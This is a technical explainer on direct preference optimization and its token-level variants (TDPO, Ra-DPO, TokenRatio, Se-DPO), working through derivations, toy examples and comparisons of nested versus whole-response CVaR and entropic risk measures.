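# Token-level nested risk measures in direct preference optimization

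## Background: preference training and measures of risk

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts a language model after its main training on large amounts of text, using pairs of responses to the same prompt in which one response is labeled as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and many variants have followed. Some of these borrow risk measures from finance. A risk measure is a function that turns an uncertain outcome into a single number, usually giving extra weight to bad possibilities. In *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) present Ra-DPO, which applies a risk measure at each token of a response.

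### Tokens and preference pairs

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, conditional on the prompt and on the text so far. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product,

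$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y^t\mid x,y^{<t}),$$

where $y^t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y^{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per token, and this is what makes it possible to rewrite a method for whole responses as a method for tokens.

The rule $\pi$ that assigns these probabilities is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. DPO uses two policies. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays fixed, while $\pi_\theta$, which has adjustable parameters $\theta$, starts as a copy of the reference model and changes during training.

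A typical source of pairs is Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset: 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant, each ending in two candidate responses and a label for the one that a person preferred. The usual notation is $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser. Such labels are noisy. When Rafailov and colleagues had people compare summaries from two trained models, the raters agreed with one another only 65% of the time. So a model of preference has to predict a probability, and the standard choice is one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives each response a reward $r(x,y)$, and sets

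$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred with probability 73%, and one whose reward is higher by 3 with probability 95%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 100 to both leaves the probabilities unchanged, and DPO depends on this property.

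### From preferences to the DPO loss

RLHF uses the labels to fit a separate reward model, then trains the policy by reinforcement learning to earn high reward without straying too far from the reference model. For a given prompt the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Without this penalty, the policy can drift to responses on which the reward model is inaccurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring ones.

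This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In words: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by an exponential in the reward, and rescale so that everything sums to one. Solving this definition for $r$ and putting the result back into the objective turns the objective into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The first is never positive, and reaches zero only at $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. (The argument lets $\pi$ be any distribution at all, which a real network can only approximate.)

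RLHF goes from the reward to the best policy. DPO runs the same equation backwards:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\log Z(x).$$

So the reward is $\beta$ times the log-probability ratio, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. That constant is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute. But both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a preference probability written purely in terms of two language models. Put the policy under training in place of $\pi^*$, and write its log-probability ratio as $\ell_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Ask for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, and the result is the DPO loss, an average over the pairs in the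 data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)\,]\big).$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model and does no sampling during training. On a summarization task with a six-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the reinforcement-learning baseline's summaries.

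A small $\beta$ leaves the policy a lot of room to move away from the reference model. Zhang and colleagues set $\beta=0.1$. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model agree, so the bracketed difference is 0 and the loss on every pair is $\log 2\approx0.693$. If training doubles the probability of $y_w$ and halves that of $y_l$, the loss falls only to about 0.626. For the implied preference to reach 90%, the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for $y_w$ must exceed the one for $y_l$ by a factor of $9^{10}$, or roughly 3.5 billion. If each response has 100 tokens, this amounts to a shift of about 12% per token.

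The DPO loss keeps the KL penalty from the original objective only through $\beta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and no term measures the divergence directly. In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tracked this divergence during DPO training on film reviews and found that it grew much faster on the dispreferred responses than on the preferred ones. They add an explicit penalty at each token, using the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the original penalty.

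### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric. With the reference model as the fixed point of comparison, the two directions for the next token $z$ are

$$\text{reverse: }\sum_z \pi_\theta(z)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)},\qquad \text{forward: }\sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_\theta(z)}.$$

Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and the reference model gives each probability 0.5. If training moves the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the reverse KL is 0.37 and the forward KL is 0.51. If the policy moves further, to 0.999 and 0.001, the reverse KL rises to 0.69 and the forward KL to 2.76. As the probability of B approaches zero, the reverse KL approaches its maximum of $\log 2\approx 0.693$, while the forward KL grows without bound.

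The two divergences differ in how they weight tokens. Reverse KL averages over the policy's distribution, so a token to which the policy assigns almost no probability contributes almost nothing. Forward KL averages over the reference model's distribution, so it penalizes the policy for dropping any token the reference model might have written. This is why reverse KL is usually called "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering." DPO inherits reverse KL. Zeng and colleagues add forward KL, summed over the positions of a response, and call this sum the sequential KL.

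Forward KL is also the mean of a random quantity, $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$ for a token drawn from the reference model. In the last example, this quantity is $-0.69$ for token A and $6.21$ for token B, each with probability $1/2$, so the mean is $2.76$. The mean doesn't show how far apart the two values are, and someone worried about the worse one might want a different summary.

### Measures of risk

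A risk measure $\Phi$ assigns one number to a random outcome $X$. The mean is the simplest case. The modern theory grew out of bank regulation. As Föllmer and Weber (2015) explain in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, the risk of a financial position is the amount of money needed to make it acceptable. The industry's standard tool, value at risk, is a quantile, a threshold that losses will exceed only with some small probability. It does not reflect how large the losses beyond that threshold are, which is a serious defect if rare disasters are the concern.

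Two properties recur in what follows. A monotone risk measure never ranks an outcome lower for being better in every case. A translation-invariant one satisfies

$$\Phi(X+c)=\Phi(X)+c$$

for any constant $c$: a sure bonus shifts the answer by exactly the bonus. The second looks like a technicality, but the derivation of Ra-DPO relies on it to carry known quantities outside $\Phi$.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) repairs the defect of the quantile by averaging over the whole tail. At tail fraction $\tau$ it is the mean of the worst $\tau$ share of outcomes. For rewards, where low is bad,

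$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(X)=\frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau} q_u(X)\,du,$$

with $q_u(X)$ the $u$-quantile of $X$.

Suppose a model's response to some prompt is harmful 5% of the time, with reward $-10$; useless 15% of the time, with reward 0; and good 80% of the time, with reward 2. The mean is $-0.5+0+1.6=1.1$. For $\tau=0.1$, fill up the worst tenth from the bottom. The harmful responses supply half of it, and the other half has to come from the useless ones, of which only a third are needed. So

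$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(X)=\frac{0.05\times(-10)+0.05\times 0}{0.1}=-5.$$

At $\tau=1$ the measure is the ordinary mean, and at any $\tau$ of 0.05 or less it is $-10$. Popular definitions get the splitting of the useless group wrong. For example, "the average of outcomes at or below the quantile" would include the whole group and give $-2.5$. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, avoided the issue by assuming distributions without jumps. Token distributions are discrete, so language models require the general version in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*.

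*Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) describes CVaR as an ordinary expectation under a pessimistic distortion, in which the probability of any outcome may grow by a factor of at most $1/\tau$, which is 10 here. The probability of the harmful responses grows from 5% to 50%, the useless responses get the remaining 50%, and the expectation is again $-5$.

The entropic risk measure works more smoothly:

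$$\mathrm{ERM}_k(X)=\frac{1}{k}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{kX}\big].$$

As $k$ approaches zero, the measure approaches the mean. For rewards, the worst outcomes dominate when $k$ is negative and the best dominate when $k$ is positive. In the example, the measure is about $-4.1$ at $k=-0.5$ and about 1.7 at $k=0.5$.

The maximum of the RLHF objective is $\beta\log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the reference model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$, so this maximum is the entropic risk measure of the reward with $k=1/\beta$. Since $k$ is positive, the measure is risk-seeking, because an optimizer that can reweight the reference model's responses benefits from a wide spread of rewards. The optimal policy still reduces harm without any risk aversion. If the reference model behaves as in the example and $\beta=2$, the optimal policy writes the harmful response about once in 7,000 tries instead of once in 20. This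 assumes that the reward reflects the harm, and a preference label may not.

### Rewards and costs

Finance usually measures losses and reinforcement learning usually measures rewards, and much confusion follows. If $C=-X$ is the cost, the bad tail is the upper one, and a risk-averse person minimizes the measure instead of maximizing it. The example in both conventions:

| | Reward $X$ | Cost $C=-X$ |
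|---|---|---|
| Bad tail | lower | upper |
| Average of the worst tenth | $-5$ | $5$ |
| Risk-averse sign of $k$ | negative | positive |
| Risk-averse entropic value, $k=\pm0.5$ | $-4.1$ | $4.1$ |
| Shape of a risk-averse measure | concave | convex |

Either column can be used, but errors arise when a formula from one is applied to a variable from the other. For example, the average of the upper tenth of the rewards is 2, the best outcome available, so training a model to raise that number would target its best outcomes. The meaning of the parameter also varies. Rockafellar and Uryasev use levels such as 0.90 and 0.95 for the share of outcomes outside the tail, so their 0.90 is $\tau=0.1$. Translation invariance has the opposite sign in the finance literature, where Föllmer and Weber write $\rho(X+m)=\rho(X)-m$, because extra cash lowers the capital a bank must hold.

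Zhang and colleagues mix the conventions for rewards and costs. Their main text requires a concave risk measure, which fits rewards, but later cites CVaR as an example of a convex, risk-averse function, which fits costs. The CVaR formula in their appendix averages the upper tail of a quantity they describe as a return. Their entropic formula, $\frac1k\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-kG}]$ with positive $k$, falls by $c$ when the return $G$ rises by $c$, contrary to the translation invariance they assume. Each statement is right for some choice of variable, but no single choice makes them all right, so whether Ra-DPO guards against bad outcomes depends on which variable is used in the formula and with which sign.

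A risk measure could enter DPO in several places. It could be applied to the reward of the complete response, or at every token to the value of what may follow, which makes it a nested risk measure. It could instead be applied to the log ratio between the policy and its reference model, as a stricter guard against model drift, the movement of the policy away from the reference. Limiting drift does not by itself reduce harm, because a policy that stays at a reference model that writes harmful responses 5% of the time will also write them 5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Ra-DPO may not be fully effective against harmful or toxic content, since their aim was to limit drift. Which of these places does a token-level method use, and does risk aversion there lower the harm rate, the share of complete sampled responses that a judge finds harmful?

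## Text generation as a sequence of token decisions

Applying a risk measure at every token requires a number for each token, but preference data contains only people's comparisons of complete responses. The usual solution is to treat text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard reinforcement learning model for sequential decisions. Zeng and colleagues did this for preference training in 2024 with token-level direct preference optimization (TDPO). Ra-DPO modifies their derivation.

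### States, actions and token rewards

A decision process has states, actions, a rule for moving from one state to the next, and rewards. For a language model, the state at step $t$ is the prompt together with the tokens so far, $s_t=[x,y^{<t}]$, and the action is the next token. Appending that token to the current state gives the next state with probability one.

Suppose each token earns a reward $R(s_t,y^t)$. Three functions then summarize what a policy $\pi$ can expect:

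$$V_\pi(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}R(s_k,y^k)\Big],\qquad Q_\pi(s_t,z)=R(s_t,z)+V_\pi([s_t,z]),\qquad A_\pi(s_t,z)=Q_\pi(s_t,z)-V_\pi(s_t).$$

The value $V_\pi$ is the average reward still to come if $\pi$ writes the rest of the response. The action-value $Q_\pi$ is the same average given that the next token is $z$. The advantage $A_\pi$ is $Q_\pi - V_\pi$, so it is positive for tokens that are better than the policy's average choice, and it averages to zero over tokens sampled from $\pi$. Once the response has ended, the value is zero. Zeng and colleagues use no discounting, so a reward at the end of a long response counts as much as one at the start.

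To connect this to preference data, they assume that the reward of a response is the sum of its token rewards, $r(x,y)=\sum_t R(s_t,y^t)$. This assumption does not mathematically restrict the reward, although it may sound like a strong claim about how people judge answers. Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026) state as a lemma in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* that every reward function has such a decomposition. For example, one can put the whole reward on the last token and zero on the others, or spread it evenly across all tokens.

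The advantages are the same whichever split one picks. Let $U(s_t)$ be the average reward of the finished response, given the text so far, if $\pi$ writes the rest. It equals the token rewards already earned plus $V_\pi(s_t)$, and therefore

$$A_\pi(s_t,y^t)=U([s_t,y^t])-U(s_t).$$

Since $U$ refers only to complete responses, the split has dropped out. A token's advantage is the amount by which it moves the expected reward of the finished response. Adding the advantages along a response makes the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

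$$r(x,y)=V_\pi(x)+\sum_t A_\pi(s_t,y^t).$$

In a toy model, the first token is A or B with equal probability. After A, the response ends with reward 0. After B, the model writes C or D with equal probability, and BC has reward 2 while BD has reward $-2$. The expected reward is 0 at the start and after either first token, so A and B both have advantage 0. After B, C has advantage 2 and D has advantage $-2$.

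### The derivation of TDPO

Zeng and colleagues begin with an objective for a single position. At each prefix $s_t$ taken from the dataset, they solve

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[A_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s_t,z)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big).$$

This is the RLHF objective with a prefix in place of the prompt and a token in place of the response. The advantage is computed for the reference model, so it scores each candidate token assuming that the reference model writes everything afterwards. The objective's form comes from trust region policy optimization, a 2015 reinforcement learning method that improves a policy while limiting how much each step changes it. It comes with a guarantee that if the new policy's average advantage, measured against the old policy, is nonnegative at every state, then the new policy's expected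 reward is at least as high as the old one's.

The solution has the same shape as DPO's:

$$\pi^*(z\mid s_t)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s_t)\,e^{Q_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s_t,z)/\beta}}{Z(s_t)},\qquad Z(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,e^{Q_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s_t,z)/\beta}.$$

Read backwards, it gives the action-value as $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(s_t)$.

Next comes the preference model. Both responses in a pair start from the same prompt, so $V_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(x)$ cancels from the difference of their rewards, and the Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the two sums of advantages:

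$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t A_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s_{1,t},y_1^t)-\sum_t A_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s_{2,t},y_2^t)\Big).$$

In DPO, the two responses share a single constant $Z(x)$, which cancels when one response's log ratio is subtracted from the other's. At the token level, each position has its own constant $Z(s_t)$, which depends on the prefix. If the winner opens with "I can't" and the loser with "Sure, first", the prefixes differ from the second position on, so the constants no longer cancel. *TGDPO* (2025) weights each token's log ratio by a separately estimated token reward, and its derivation leaves a weighted sum of $\log Z$ terms along the winner minus another along the loser.

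Advantages get rid of the constants in a different way. $V_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s_t)$ is the average of $Q_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s_t,z)$ over the reference model's choices, and $\log Z(s_t)$ is the same for every $z$. It therefore appears in both $Q$ and $V$ and cancels within the position, before anyone compares two responses:

$$A_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s_t,z)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(z\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s_t)}-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{z'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi^*(z'\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z'\mid s_t)}\Big].$$

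The subtracted expectation, with its minus sign, is the forward KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to $\pi^*$. So the forward KL is a by-product of averaging $Q$ to get $V$, and no one added it as a penalty. (Ra-DPO puts a risk measure in place of this average, and a sequential risk ratio results.) Summing over positions gives

$$r(x,y)=V_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(x)+\beta\big[\ell^*(y)+K^*(y)\big],\qquad K_\theta(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big),$$

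where $K_\theta$ is the sequential KL, $\ell$ is the log-probability ratio as before, and the star marks the optimal policy.

The formula holds in the toy model. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy leaves the first token at even odds and raises the probability of C from 0.5 to 0.982. For BC, the log-probability ratio is 0.675 and the sequential KL is 1.325, which add up to the reward of 2. For BD, they are $-3.325$ and 1.325, which add up to $-2$.

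Sequential KL, $K_\theta(y)$, measures how far the model has drifted from the reference model along one particular text, which is different from the divergence between the two models. Tang and Munos (2025) state in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that the KL divergence over complete sequences equals the expected sum of the token-level divergences, with the sequences sampled from the model that comes first in the divergence. $K_\theta(y)$ would therefore equal the forward KL for whole responses if it were averaged over responses sampled from the reference model. TDPO instead evaluates it on the two responses in a training pair, which come from a dataset.

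At the optimal policy, the divergence at one position, times $\beta$, equals $\beta\log Z(s_t)-V_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s_t)$. The first term is the entropic risk measure of the action-value with $k=1/\beta$, and the second is the mean of the action-value. Their difference is large where the choice of next token strongly affects the expected reward and zero where every choice leads to the same expected reward. In the toy model, it is 0 at the first token and 1.325 after B.

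### Two losses

Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy under training and maximizing the probability of the labels gives the loss that follows from the derivation, TDPO₁:

$$\mathcal{L}_1=-\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\big(\beta[\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)]-\beta[K_\theta(y_l)-K_\theta(y_w)]\big).$$

In a hypothetical pair with $\beta=0.1$, the winner's log-probability ratio exceeds the loser's by 10, and the sequential KL is 5 on the winner and 15 on the loser. Under DPO's loss, the winner is preferred with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. In TDPO₁, the extra divergence on the loser cancels the margin, so the probability is 50%. The size of the gradient is proportional to one minus this probability, so TDPO₁ still has a large gradient on this pair, while DPO's has already shrunk.

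The loss also has an unwelcome consequence. Minimizing it pushes $K_\theta(y_l)$ down, as one would hope, and pushes $K_\theta(y_w)$ up. In the formula for the reward the sequential KL carries a plus sign, so raising the divergence along the winner raises the winner's implied reward. Zeng and colleagues noticed this, and as they cared more about stable training than about speed, they changed the loss. Their TDPO₂ is

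$$\mathcal{L}_2=-\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\big(\beta[\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)]-\alpha\beta[K_\theta(y_l)-\mathrm{sg}(K_\theta(y_w))]\big).$$

The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ keeps the value of $K_\theta(y_w)$ in the loss but treats it as a constant in the gradient. The weight $\alpha$ scales the whole divergence term. On film reviews, $\alpha$ values of 1 and above made the reward hard to raise, and Zeng and colleagues chose 0.5.

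Both changes are sensible engineering choices, but they depart from the derivation, which gives $\alpha=1$ and a gradient through both divergences. After the stop-gradient, the training step is no longer the gradient of the Bradley–Terry likelihood above.

The 2024 results from Zeng and colleagues show the difference. They made the reference model by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on the preferred responses in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. They then trained it further with each method, including a version of DPO that uses forward KL instead of reverse KL. They scored the accuracy of the responses relative to the preferred ones in the test set, and measured diversity as the predictive entropy over 25 sampled responses.

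| Method | Accuracy (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with forward KL | 54.71 | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43 | 3.196 |
| TDPO₁ | 60.08 | 4.727 |
| TDPO₂ | 67.33 | 4.915 |

The derived loss, TDPO₁, accounts for most of the gain in diversity, but nearly all of the eight-point gain in accuracy over DPO comes from adding the stop-gradient and $\alpha$. The accuracy result is therefore better evidence for a well-chosen regularizer than for the token-level theory. The test prompts include sensitive ones, but neither column gives the share of responses that a judge would find harmful.

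Later tests on larger models were less favorable to TDPO. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared it with DPO on six standard benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and truthfulness. On Llama 3 8B, TDPO averaged 67.91 and DPO 66.24. On Mistral 7B, TDPO averaged 58.41 and DPO 59.30, and TDPO lost six points on grade-school mathematics. The paper also grouped TDPO with DPO among the methods whose samples become more alike, which is hard to reconcile with the entropy gap reported in 2024.

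On 200 held-out prompts from the Helpful and Harmless data, a judge model preferred TDPO's response to the dataset's preferred response 90.5% of the time and DPO's 87.5% of the time, a difference of about six prompts. A different judge model scored the starting model, which had no preference training, higher than both TDPO and DPO.

### DPO as soft Q-learning

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, start from the same decision process and come back to the original DPO loss, with no KL term. They differ from Zeng and colleagues over who writes the rest of the response. TDPO values a token as if the reference model will continue. The alternative is to value it as if the optimal policy will, with the KL penalty still in force at each later step. That gives the soft value

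$$V^*(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,e^{(R(s,z)+V^*([s,z]))/\beta}.$$

In "soft" Q-learning a log of an average exponential replaces the hard maximum of ordinary Q-learning, a family of methods that learn action-values and then pick the best action. The optimal policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(z\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid s)}=R(s,z)+V^*([s,z])-V^*(s).$$

In the sum over a response's tokens, each $V^*$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the value at the end, which is zero, and the value at the prompt, which both responses share. The constants therefore cancel between the two responses, leaving the DPO loss. A model's logits, the raw scores that it turns into token probabilities, can then be treated as the optimal action-values of some reward function.

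In the toy model, the two derivations have different target policies. Both raise the probability of C after B to 0.982. TDPO's target gives B a probability of 50%, because the average reward after B is 0 if the reference model finishes the response. DPO's target gives B a probability of 79%, because it accounts for the better choice of token after B. The expected reward is 1.52 for DPO's target and 0.96 for TDPO's. Subtracting the KL penalty leaves 0.87 for DPO and 0.66 for TDPO.

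TDPO's closed form is thus the best single step away from the reference model, while DPO's is the optimum of the full RLHF objective. Both can represent the same preference labels, with the sequential KL term accounting for the difference in TDPO's expression for the reward. Both methods also treat text as a sequence of token decisions, but they use different value functions.

The soft Q-learning paper also explains why the probability of the preferred responses often falls during DPO training. For a token sampled from the reference model, the expected log ratio is minus the forward KL divergence. It starts at zero, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, and any change to the policy's token probabilities takes it below zero. If the reference model was fine-tuned on the preferred responses, as is common, their probability therefore drops on average. TDPO's token score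 adds the KL divergence back, so the sequential KL works as a baseline that keeps the score's average under the reference model at zero.

Both views suggest that a model trained on whole-response labels might learn which tokens were at fault. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on a summary of a post about a salary negotiation, changing an offer of 38k to 250k and an entry-level job to a management position. The trained model's log ratios identified the false tokens, with little change for the others. The conclusions are qualitative and rest on this example and a few more in an appendix.

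Preference labels also cannot determine a unique set of token rewards, even in principle. If $h$ is any function of the text so far that is zero at the prompt and at the end, adding $h(s_{t+1})-h(s_t)$ to each token reward changes no response's total, so no preference label can distinguish the old rewards from the new ones. The log ratio selects one set by convention, crediting each token with the change in the soft value of the outcome. That may be a good convention, but a reader would not necessarily call a token with a bad log ratio harmful. The Q-learning interpretation does not provide a training method either, since a naive Q-learning update on a language model's logits is ineffective, according to *ShiQ*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper.

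### Preferences at each token

In both derivations the Bradley–Terry model still applies to complete responses, and only its inputs have a token-level form. Oi et al. and Nguyen et al. object to this and instead apply the model at every position, so that one labeled pair yields many small comparisons. Oi et al. sum the log-probabilities of these comparisons, which moves the sum over tokens in the DPO loss outside the $\log\sigma$. This raised Llama 3 8B's score on grade-school mathematics from 64.4% to 68.1% when they cut each response into 256 pieces.

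Nguyen and colleagues keep TDPO's objective and its closed-form policy. Their complaint is that TDPO spreads a response-level signal over the positions and leaves the best choice at each prefix implicit. In their model the winner's token at position $t$ beats the loser's token at position $t$ with probability $\sigma(S_w-S_l)$, where the score $S$ is either the action-value or the advantage. The two tokens follow different prefixes, so a correction remains at each position. With action-values it is the ratio of the two partition functions, which a small extra network learns to predict. With advantages it is

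$$w_t=\exp\big(\mathrm{KL}_t(y_l)-\mathrm{KL}_t(y_w)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the forward KL at position $t$. This is TDPO's divergence term again, now one position at a time.

On Llama 3 8B, the two variants averaged 70.4 and 70.5 across the six benchmarks, about four points above DPO. Fixing $w_t=1$, which removes the correction, gave 68.4, so about half of the gain over DPO comes from comparing position by position and the other half from the correction.

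The probability model behind this is odd, though, because it treats the probability that one response beats another as a product over positions. If the winner's token is preferable with probability 0.6 at each of two positions, the winner wins with probability 0.36 and loses with probability 0.16, which leaves 0.48 unassigned. The product is the probability of winning at every position, which isn't what the person who labeled the pair was asked to judge. It also compares the fifth token of one text with the fifth token of another, regardless of what those tokens are. Nguyen and colleagues concede part of this when they describe the method as a surrogate that response-level preferences induce. The benchmark gains are evidence that the surrogate is useful, but they don't show that it describes the labels correctly.

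Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, object that DPO gives all tokens equal weight in its sum, and that the token-level alternatives, among which they count TDPO, mostly fix each token's importance in advance. The second criticism fits TDPO poorly, since its KL term changes with the policy at every training step. They found that token importance changes a great deal during training. Only about a third of the tokens in the top fifth by learned weight early on were still there at the end. They therefore let the strength of the KL penalty vary by position, as $\beta_t$, and use a small network to update a weight for each token during training. The network takes as inputs the size of the token's log ratio and, as a proxy for noise, the reference model's entropy at that position.

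Two steps in the derivation by Zhao and colleagues are weak. First, with a separate penalty at each position, the partition functions again fail to cancel. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and call the loss an approximation. The second problem, the direction of the weighting, is more basic. Their formula for the token reward is $\beta_t$ times the log ratio plus a constant, so positions with a large $\beta_t$ ought to count for more. But they multiply by a weight of $\beta/\beta_t$, which makes positions with a small $\beta_t$ count for more. The weighting may well be a good heuristic, but it does not follow from a position-specific KL penalty.

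The heuristic has mixed results. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a model judges answers to instructions, rose from 40.8% with DPO to 50.6%. A version that froze the weights after a short warm-up reached only 41.2%, which is fair evidence for continuing to update them. On MT-Bench, a multi-turn test that a model also scores, the average fell from 8.2 to 6.9.

In *TLRS-DPO*, Ji and Wan (2026) use "risk" in a simpler sense, to mean an unusually high log ratio on a token of a rejected response. Their method involves neither a decision process nor a risk measure.

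## Risk at every step and risk over the whole response

When text generation is treated as a decision process, a risk measure can act once, on the total cost of the finished response, or at every token, on the value of what may follow. Both methods give the same result for the ordinary mean, because the average of the averages is the overall average. With CVaR the results usually differ, and either can be larger.

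### The two definitions

Costs are easier to follow than rewards here, so high values are bad and $\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau$ averages over the largest $\tau$ share of outcomes. Let $C(x,y)$ be the total cost of a complete response, for example 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it is not. A whole-response risk measure, which the literature also calls static, applies $\Phi$ once to that cost:

$$\rho_{\text{whole}}(x)=\Phi_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[C(x,y)\big].$$

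A nested risk measure works backwards from the end. Set $W([x,y])=C(x,y)$ for a finished response, and for an unfinished text $s_t$ let

$$W(s_t)=\Phi_{z\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)}\big[W([s_t,z])\big].$$

The nested risk of the prompt is $W(x)$. For a three-token response, it is $\Phi[\Phi[\Phi[C]]]$, where the innermost $\Phi$ covers the choice of the third token given the first two, and the outermost covers the choice of the first.

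If the total cost is a sum of token costs $c(s_t,y^t)$, translation invariance allows the costs already incurred to move outside $\Phi$. What remains is a recursion for the cost still to come,

$$V(s_t)=\Phi_{z\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)}\big[c(s_t,z)+V([s_t,z])\big],$$

with $V=0$ once the response has ended. This is the ordinary value function with $\Phi$ in place of the expectation.

### Two tokens at a tail fraction of 10%

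Suppose a response has two tokens, each bad with probability 10% independently of the other, and the cost is the number of bad tokens. The mean cost is 0.2. Both tokens are bad 1% of the time, and exactly one is bad 18% of the time. The worst tenth of responses therefore contains all of the two-error cases and half of the one-error cases, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C)=\frac{0.01\times2+0.09\times1}{0.1}=1.1.$$

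The nested measure is calculated starting from the second token. Whatever the first token was, the worst tenth of outcomes for the second are all bad tokens, so its CVaR is 1. The same holds for the first token, and the total is 2. This is the total for a response in which both tokens are bad, which happens once in a hundred responses. The gap widens with length. For 100 such tokens, the mean is 10, the whole-response CVaR is about 15.5, and the nested CVaR is 100.

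Now suppose that each token turns the response harmful with probability 6%, and that harm costs 1 no matter how often it happens. The response is harmful with probability $1-0.94^2=11.64\%$. That is more than a tenth, so the whole-response CVaR is 1. In the nested calculation, a response that is still harmless after the first token has a risk of $0.06/0.1=0.6$, and one that is already harmful has a risk of 1. The worst tenth of outcomes at the first token therefore contains the harmful 6% plus another 4% from the harmless branch:

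$$\frac{0.06\times1+0.04\times0.6}{0.1}=0.84.$$

Here nesting gives the lower number.

| Cost over two tokens, $\tau=10\%$ | Mean | Whole-response CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of bad tokens, each with probability 10% | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Harm counted once, 6% chance at each token | 0.116 | 1 | 0.84 |

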